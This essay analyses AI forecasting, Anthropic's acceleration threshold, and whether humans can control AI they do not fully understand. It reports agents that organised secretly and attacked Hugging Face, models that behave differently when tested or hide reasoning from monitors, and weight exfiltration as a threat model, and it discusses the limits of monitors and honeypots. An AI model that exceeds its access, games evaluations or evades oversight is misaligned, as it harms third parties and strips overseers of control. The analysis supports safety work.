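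Past estimates of the feedback have also been wrong. *METR time horizons now 10x year*, a post on LessWrong, estimated that models would need time horizons of roughly six months before AI could double the pace of research inside companies, and expected this in early 2028. METR found that AI had roughly doubled the pace of research at Anthropic in October 2026. Either the post set the requirement much too high, or METR has credited AI with progress that had other causes.

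### When the tests run out

Forecasters also need to know how capable current models are, and this is becoming harder to measure. Testers estimate a model's 50% time horizon by fitting a curve to its success rate on tasks of many lengths, which is precise only if the model fails a fair number of them. If it passes nearly all of them, testers learn that the time horizon is long but not how long, and a few results on the hardest tasks can change the estimate a lot. Opus 4.6's estimated time horizon of 12 hours was twice that of GPT-5.2, released two months earlier, but the uncertainty in the estimate was much larger than that difference. Todd similarly warned in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the apparent acceleration with Mythos rested on a single data point.

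Longer tasks would help, but testers need to know how long those tasks take people. If three skilled people each did 20 tasks of 500 hours, the work would take 30,000 hours, or about 15 working years. Testers therefore have to estimate many of the lengths. If their estimates are half the true values, the measured time horizon will also be half its true value.

On 20 November 2026, METR published new results in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the researchers added tasks that they estimate would take people far longer than the original ones, along with more open-ended tasks. Some capabilities were still improving exponentially, but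 models were weaker at tasks that need judgement than at programming.

In one of the new tasks, models designed tests of AI, and METR's researchers found none of the designs useful. In another, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Judgement is also harder to train by reinforcement learning, because it may take months to find out whether a decision, such as the choice of a research direction, was good.

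These results matter to the feedback dispute because AI research needs both kinds of work. If judgement improves slowly, people will have to keep choosing the experiments, and faster programming will speed research up by less. But forecasters can't extrapolate from a result of zero, so they can't tell whether the first useful design will come next month or in five years. Kapoor, a co-author of *AI as Normal Technology*, welcomed the more creative tests and was not surprised by the results.

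Even people with the same private data can disagree about an existing model. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from its models as of July 2026 were low, but thought those models might already have crossed one of the company's early warning thresholds.

### Inputs that people choose

What happens over the next three years depends partly on decisions that companies and governments haven't made yet. A large data centre and its power supply take years to plan and build, so anyone forecasting next year's computing power can count sites already under construction. Someone forecasting 2029 has to guess what investors will pay for, how many chips manufacturers will make and which power projects will get permission.

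METR saw no evidence that compute, data or a lack of new algorithms would seriously hold Anthropic back over the next 12 months. But its view of these limits changed several times as it got more information, and it isn't confident in its conclusion. Its assessment also ends well before the period in which forecasts diverge most. *METR time horizons now 10x year* expects that spending on chips can't keep growing this fast much beyond 2030, after which progress would slow. Todd suggested that a similar limit could apply sooner, because Mythos might owe its jump to an unusually large increase in training compute that Anthropic can't repeat each time.

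Companies may also choose to slow down. After Amodei called for a slower pace in September 2026, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, while Jensen Huang of Nvidia and President Trump disagreed, according to The Indian Express. The faster AI is progressing, the more a slowdown would change a forecast. A six-week halt in all progress would lower the fastest forecast in the first table by about 28% at any later date. A one-year halt would lower its 30-month figure from 14,700 hours to about 850, but would lower the slowest forecast's figure only from 300 to about 80.

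Forecasts can change the outcomes they predict. A government that expects superintelligence in 2027 has more reason to intervene than one that expects it in 2040, and if it does intervene, the forecast may turn out wrong. A forecast can also help bring about the progress it predicts, because a company that expects its rivals to double their pace may spend more to keep up.

A forecaster can handle this by stating her assumptions. Kokotajlo, for example, warns that people will probably lose control of AI unless someone substantially slows the companies down. In a made-up example, suppose a forecaster gives an event a 60% chance without a slowdown and a 10% chance with one, and thinks there is a 50% chance of a slowdown. Her overall forecast is 0.5 × 60% + 0.5 × 10%, or 35%. Another forecaster could agree with her completely about the technology but give a slowdown only a 20% chance, which would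 make his overall forecast 50%.

### Knowing what is coming without knowing when

Amodei's 2023 figures for the growth of computing power suggested that developers might know where AI is heading and be unsure only about the date. The first table gives this view some support too. The time needed to reach a time horizon of H is

t = T × log₂(H/H₀)

A time horizon of 12 hours must double about 7.4 times to reach 2,000 hours, roughly a year of a person's work. If each doubling takes 89 days, the horizon reaches that length in late 2027. If each takes 131 days, it does so in autumn 2028, and at 196 days, in early 2030. The earliest and latest dates are a little over two years apart, even though the time horizons predicted for August 2028 differ by a factor of 48.

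The view holds only if growth continues. If each doubling takes longer than the last, the time horizon still reaches 2,000 hours, but perhaps decades later than expected. If growth stops at a ceiling of 1,000 hours, it never reaches 2,000. Years of steady growth are evidence against a nearby ceiling, but they don't rule out one just beyond the data, as with the S-shaped curves for reinforcement learning.

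A single number also leaves out much of what people want to know. A time horizon of 2,000 hours on tasks that a computer can check would not show whether the model could choose a good research direction or run a company. AI also hasn't gained skills in the order people expected. By late 2026 it had produced proposed solutions to Millennium Prize problems, while Erdil was still predicting robots that could fold laundry at roughly human speed. A forecaster would have to know which skills arrive first, because a company with superb programmers and poor judges of research will develop differently from one that also has good judges.

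A prediction with no date is very hard to prove wrong. If someone predicts that AI will one day do all scientific research, slow progress cannot refute it. Kokotajlo and Erdil avoid this problem by giving probabilities for a fixed period, so events can count for or against their forecasts.

How much the date matters depends on the decision. An engineer who knows a river will flood sometime in the next 30 years has reason to build a levee, but a mayor can't order an evacuation on the same information. A government can fund research on AI safety without knowing whether very capable systems will arrive in 2027 or 2040. A student choosing a five-year degree, or a company deciding whether to build a power station, needs a narrower range.

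A forecast of where AI will be in two or three years depends on the pace of progress. A forecaster who knew the order of every future milestone, but not the pace, could say only that in August 2028 a model might do work that takes a person two months, or work that takes a person seven years.

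## Whether control requires understanding or prediction

If nobody can say whether a model in August 2028 will manage two months of a person's work or seven years of it, people may conclude that nobody can control what is coming. The usual argument has four steps:

1. To control a system, people must be able to predict what it will do.
2. To predict what it will do, they must understand how it works.
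3. Nobody can fully understand an advanced AI system.
4. So nobody can control one.

The word "fully" appears only in step 3, so the conclusion follows only if step 2 also requires full understanding. That version of step 2 is false. Doctors predicted the effects of aspirin for decades without knowing its mechanism, and OpenAI forecast GPT-4's loss without being able to explain the model's answers. If step 2 requires only some understanding, it is more plausible, but step 3 doesn't show that this requirement is unmet, since researchers can partly explain some of what models do. The undecidability results don't support the argument either. They show that no single method works for every program, which doesn't rule out knowing how a particular program behaves.

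Step 1 is also ambiguous. A parent who can't predict where a toddler will crawl can still put a gate at the top of the stairs, and only needs to predict that the gate will hold. People can also control a system by watching it and correcting it as they go, which requires even less prediction.

### Controlling what nobody fully understands

In 1949 the Australian psychiatrist John Cade reported that lithium calmed patients with mania. Researchers still disagree about how it works, and a dose only slightly too high is poisonous. Doctors don't need to know how it works to use it safely, because they know from earlier patients which blood levels help and which do harm. They measure the lithium in each patient's blood and adjust the dose.

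Engineers could control the speed of steam engines without a mathematical theory, but they needed one to know when their control would fail. From 1788, James Watt fitted steam engines with a governor, a device with two spinning balls that rose as the engine sped up, which partly closed the steam valve and slowed the engine down again. Some governors made engines swing between too fast and too slow. James Clerk Maxwell worked out the conditions under which this would happen in a mathematical analysis he published in 1868, after governors had been in use for 80 years.

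A thermostat shows how such a failure can arise. Suppose that a system can both heat and cool a room, and that every hour it removes a fraction k of the error it measures:

new error = old error − k × measured error

If the room starts 10°C too cold and k is 0.8, the error is 2°C after one hour and 0.4°C after two. The controller needs no information about the walls or the weather. If its readings are two hours old, however, it keeps heating after the room is warm enough. The room is then 15.6°C too hot after four hours and 21.5°C too cold after eight, and the swings keep growing. With the same delay and k = 0.2, the room comes within half a degree of the target in six hours and stays there. A controller with delayed measurements can still succeed if it makes small changes, as long as the room's temperature doesn't change quickly by itself.

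People also control organisations they don't fully understand. The head of a company with 10,000 employees doesn't know what most of them are doing at any moment. She relies on budgets, audits and the power to dismiss people, and these work only if the reports she gets are honest. Nick Leeson, a trader in Singapore, hid losses that reached about £827 million and bankrupted Barings Bank in 1995. He also ran the office that settled his trades, so the bank depended on him for the records it should have used to check him.

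### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI found only on 20 July that its own agents had probably been responsible, according to its technical report on the incident.

OpenAI knew that the agents might be skilled hackers, since it was testing for that, but it apparently hadn't foreseen that they would organise themselves or attack an outside company. In an investigation published on 26 August, METR found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to find out how the test's scoring program worked, rather than to steal the answers.

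If an investigator spent one minute on each message or file, reading them all would take about 1,170 hours, or 29 working weeks. Investigators can use AI to search the record, but then they depend on one model's account of what other models did.

OpenAI began containing the agents on the day it identified them, more than five weeks before it and METR published their explanations. It had to know which agents to stop, but not why they acted as they did. The incident is therefore poor evidence that control requires understanding, but better evidence that it requires prompt measurement, which OpenAI lacked for at least nine days.

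### Where the comparisons weaken

When agents get tasks that nobody has tried before, their developers have no earlier cases from which to learn the safe range. By contrast, a patient on lithium usually resembles many earlier patients, and a steam engine faces the same kinds of disturbance every day. A new tool can also change an agent's abilities overnight, while a patient's kidney function rarely changes that fast.

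Copies of a model also tend to fail in the same way at the same time. Suppose each of 1,200 employees had a 1% chance of joining an attack and decided independently. About 12 would join, and the chance of 700 doing so would be practically zero. But agents that run on the same weights are likely to respond similarly to similar inputs, and these agents could also influence one another through their messages. A company can ask one employee to check another because the two have different motives and habits, so it gets less protection if the checker is a copy of the model it is checking.

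Unlike lithium in a blood test, some models have shown signs of recognising when they are being tested and acting differently. Employees may also behave better during an audit, which companies deal with partly through surprise inspections. The equivalent for AI is a honeypot, a situation in which a model could apparently do harm without anyone noticing. Barnett and Thiergart point out that a honeypot can expose a model that would do harm but can't prove that a model wouldn't, since the model may have recognised the trap.

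Developers can watch everything an agent does, which no employer can do with its staff. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* gives Anthropic's figures for August 2026, when about 30,000 agents at a time were doing research and engineering on the company's most-used internal platform. A monitoring program checked every action before the agent could carry it out. It analysed more than a billion decisions and blocked about one in 47,000, or at least 21,000. A separate system looked for problems afterwards and flagged roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review. People saw about 50 of those, or one in 2,000. This can work well if the software includes the worst cases in those 50, but the people who read them can't tell which cases it ranked too low.

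Anthropic's prospectus warned investors that the company might lose sight of some processes in a way that made them hard for any group of people to understand and control. According to Infobae's *Claude ya escribe el 90% del código de Anthropic* (2026), the company also doesn't expect to be able to let Claude safely build its own successors without meaningful human oversight or understanding, even if this becomes technically possible. The word "or" leaves open whether oversight without understanding would be enough.

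All the methods of correction described so far assume that people survive the mistake and can still correct it. Barnett and Thiergart give the example of a model that evades its developer's security during training or internal use and copies its weights to a server that nobody monitors. The developer may then have no way to stop it. Step 1 of the argument is closest to the truth for mistakes like this, because people have to prevent them the first time. To do that, people need to know in advance which actions could be irreversible and whether the barriers against them will hold, though they still don't need to predict every action.

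### A threshold fixed in advance

People can prepare for a danger without knowing when it will arrive if they decide in advance how to respond to certain signs of it. A town that can't forecast floods can still decide to evacuate whenever the river reaches four metres.

Anthropic has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress" in its Responsible Scaling Policy, the rules it has published for handling dangerous capabilities. As Cotra summarises it, the company meets this threshold when two things are true:

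- It observes or expects its models to improve at twice the fastest sustained pace from before AI contributed much to the research.
- This is plausibly due to AI automating the research, rather than to more computing power or other inputs.

Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, adds that the trend must seem likely to accelerate progress even more if it continues. Making researchers twice as productive isn't enough, because the doubling refers to the models' progress. A single model that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost would also meet the threshold.

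Within three months, Anthropic went from saying it had not reached the threshold to saying it had. The last entry below relies on Zinner's article, which lists a bot as co-author but quotes the company's filing directly.

| Date in 2026 | What Anthropic or METR said |
|---|---|
| August | Anthropic's public risk report: AI is speeding up research, but by less than a factor of 2 |
| 26 October | Anthropic's prospectus: it may not identify a significant acceleration until afterwards |
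| 2 November | Amended prospectus: it "may imminently meet" the threshold, and it has missed an acceleration in the past |
| 5 November | METR: the models of 15 July may plausibly have crossed the threshold already |
| 9 November | Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5.2: this model hasn't met it, though the assessment is uncertain |
| 10 November | Second amended prospectus: Anthropic has met it, based on expected future models and its overall rate of progress |

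The last two statements don't conflict, because on 9 November Anthropic was assessing only Claude Mythos 5.2, while a day later it also took into account models it expected to build.

METR based its view on a private version of the August report. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compares the two versions. Anthropic told the public that the acceleration factor was "not yet" 2. Privately, it gave a central estimate just below 2 and thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but said that a factor above 2 seemed plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the report's indicators. It thought Anthropic should have described the result as roughly 2 and, according to ETV Bharat, judged that the public version "overall understates" the acceleration.

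The disagreement about the facts was small. By Zinner's account, most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking the July models had not crossed the threshold. METR also agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from those models was low. But a threshold requires a yes-or-no answer, so a small difference in measurement can change the result. METR's later estimate of 1.9 times was too rough to show whether the true value was above or below 2.

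A company can allow for this by acting on the probability that it has crossed the line. Suppose that an unnecessary precaution costs 1 unit, that missing a necessary one costs c units, and that the probability of having crossed is p. Acting has an expected cost of 1 − p, and waiting has one of c × p, so the company should act when

p > 1 / (1 + c)

If missing a needed precaution is nine times as bad as taking a needless one, the company should act once the probability of crossing the threshold reaches 10%. Under that rule, judging a crossing "plausible" would probably have been enough reason to act in July. A company that waited until crossing was more likely than not would have done nothing.

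Measurements also lag behind changes in the pace of progress. Suppose a company measures its progress over the past 12 months, and its pace doubles overnight. After m months it will measure a speedup of 1 + m/12, which is 1.25 after three months and 1.5 after six. It won't measure a factor of 2 until a year has passed, by which time it will have made two years of progress at the old pace. With a shorter window, the company would detect the change sooner but could also mistake one unusually good model for a trend. Anthropic avoids some of this delay by including what it expects as well as what it observes, but its threshold then depends on the forecasts that thresholds were meant to make less important. Outsiders can't judge those forecasts, because Anthropic removed them from METR's public assessment.

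Some tools for measuring progress have also stopped working. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that Anthropic kept its rating for automated research at "low", but with less conviction than before, because models did too well on its best task-based tests for the results to be informative. Anthropic also disclosed in the report an eleven-month gap in its safeguard classifiers that it hadn't noticed earlier.

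Even with perfect measurements, a threshold protects people only if crossing it leads to action. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, explains that by that point Anthropic planned to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring everything that happened in its AI development, including misconduct by staff and AI systems. Anthropic calls this monitoring "eyes on everything". It also planned systematic checks of its models' aims. Anthropic recommends stricter measures for the whole industry, but said in its policy that it could not commit to following them alone.

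Outside reviewers can make it harder for a company to reinterpret the limits it set for itself. METR got unusual access to Anthropic, but the company decided how much of its report of about 100 pages the public could read. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that critics question whether METR can act as a check on a company whose cooperation it needs. Unlike bank examiners, such reviewers still depend on company policy for access. But METR published a conclusion that Anthropic had not drawn in its own public report, which is some evidence of independence.

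### A safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Engineers have long prepared them for nuclear plants and offshore oil platforms. In September 2026, OpenAI proposed requiring developers to give this kind of demonstration before taking their next step.

A threshold lets development continue until someone finds evidence of danger, whereas a safety case requirement stops it until someone provides evidence of safety. The two rules may lead to the same decision when the evidence is good, but when it is poor, only the threshold lets a company continue. Someone who thinks that models are hard to understand will therefore tend to prefer safety cases, though these can also hold up harmless systems.

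In a safety case, a developer might argue that its model can't do serious harm, or that it could but safeguards would stop it. Barnett and Thiergart examine a premise on which the claim of inability often rests, that if a model doesn't show a skill in tests, it probably can't use that skill to cause harm. This holds only if the testers brought out everything the model can do, which they can't be sure of. An argument from safeguards needs less evidence about skill, but the developer must still list the ways the model might get past them, and the model may find a way that isn't on the list.

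The other premise is that weaker forms of a dangerous skill will appear early enough to serve as a warning. How long the warning lasts depends on the pace of progress. If capability doubles every T days and the dangerous level is B times the level at which the warning sign appears, developers have

T × log₂(B)

days between the two. For example, suppose that the sign appears when a model's time horizon is a quarter of the dangerous length. At one doubling every 131 days, developers have 262 days. If the pace doubles, they have 131, and a company that tests its models every six months could miss the warning altogether. If the sign and the danger appear together, no testing schedule is frequent enough.

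A safety case gives other people something definite to criticise. A reviewer who can see the written argument can find a missing step in it, even if nobody can supply the missing evidence. When METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February report on the catastrophic risk from automated research, it published both its original review and an updated one, and it expected Anthropic to revise the report's public version to match. METR found that much of the evidence Anthropic later removed had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were very uncertain about how to interpret it. Two careful reviewers could therefore read the same case and disagree about whether the model had passed.

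### Whether to slow down

Both a threshold and a safety case work better when people have more time to measure and check. Rodriguez points out that if AI keeps speeding up AI research, people have less and less time to verify that each model is safe before it helps build the next. Barnett and Thiergart add that if AI does the research, evaluators may no longer understand the research well enough to know which skills to test for.

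Paul Christiano, a member of OpenAI's board speaking for himself, wants a pause until alignment and security are much better, as Zvi reports in *Quickly, There's No Time*. Christiano thinks AI could take over within 6 to 12 months. The case for slowing down would hold even if the danger were ten years away, because a developer that measures slowly can keep control by taking smaller steps, like the thermostat with old readings.

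Other people think that understanding comes mainly from using these systems. In 2023 OpenAI defended gradual release by arguing that people should learn from weaker models rather than have only one chance to get a powerful one right. There is good evidence for this view. Users discovered that GPT-3 did better on hard problems when it wrote out its reasoning, and Amodei has said that companies can't truly know what a model can do until a million people have used it. OpenAI also learned something from the attack on Hugging Face that it had missed in its planning, though another company suffered part of the harm.

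During a pause in training stronger models, people could still learn from deploying and studying the ones they already have. But some behaviour appears only in newer models. Researchers who had studied only GPT-5.6 Sol would have underestimated how well its successor could keep incriminating information out of its written reasoning, though they would still have had enough unanswered questions about the older model for years of work.

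AI may also speed up the research that makes models easier to understand. In one week in July, Anthropic gave safety work about 6% of its research computing power overall, but about 12% of the computing power it used for AI-driven research. If AI sped up safety research as much as other research, faster progress wouldn't necessarily leave understanding further behind. An equal speedup would be less likely if safety research depended more on judgement, because Kinniment and colleagues found models weaker at judgement than at programming. A delay helps only if people use the extra time to study and secure their models.

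According to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, Amodei announced on 30 November that Anthropic had moved the start of its next large training run from November to January. The company will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research that makes later models more capable, with an exemption for work on safety, security and alignment. Amodei wants Congress to make every leading developer wait 60 to 90 days. Anthropic's 14-day wait is a little longer than the nine days OpenAI took to connect its agents with the attack on Hugging Face. It would be too short to catch a fault that took a month to notice, but a wait of 60 to 90 days would leave time to find it.

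The writer at Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see the day training starts. The company also decides for itself which work counts as safety research. He believes Anthropic did move something, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk, but he thinks the dates cannot be verified. Evaluators inside the company could answer part of this objection, and Anthropic has said it is giving six METR staff access like that of employees. They could check a date more easily than judge whether a project was really about safety.

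A company that slows down alone may also fall behind less careful rivals and lose its influence over how the most powerful models are built. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Zvi concluded from the prospectus that Anthropic would not slow down unless the rest of the industry did, beyond letting in outside evaluators. Anthropic's delay and its 14-day rule are a partial exception, though both are small compared with what Christiano wants. People who oppose a slowdown because rivals would not join it could consistently support a mandatory one for everyone, but people who think developers can learn only by deploying models could not.

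Zvi thinks a plan should work whether superintelligence arrives by 2027 or later. Better security for model weights would be useful in either case. A fixed-length pause is harder to justify without knowing the date, because a government that uses it too early may struggle to get support for another when the danger is closer.
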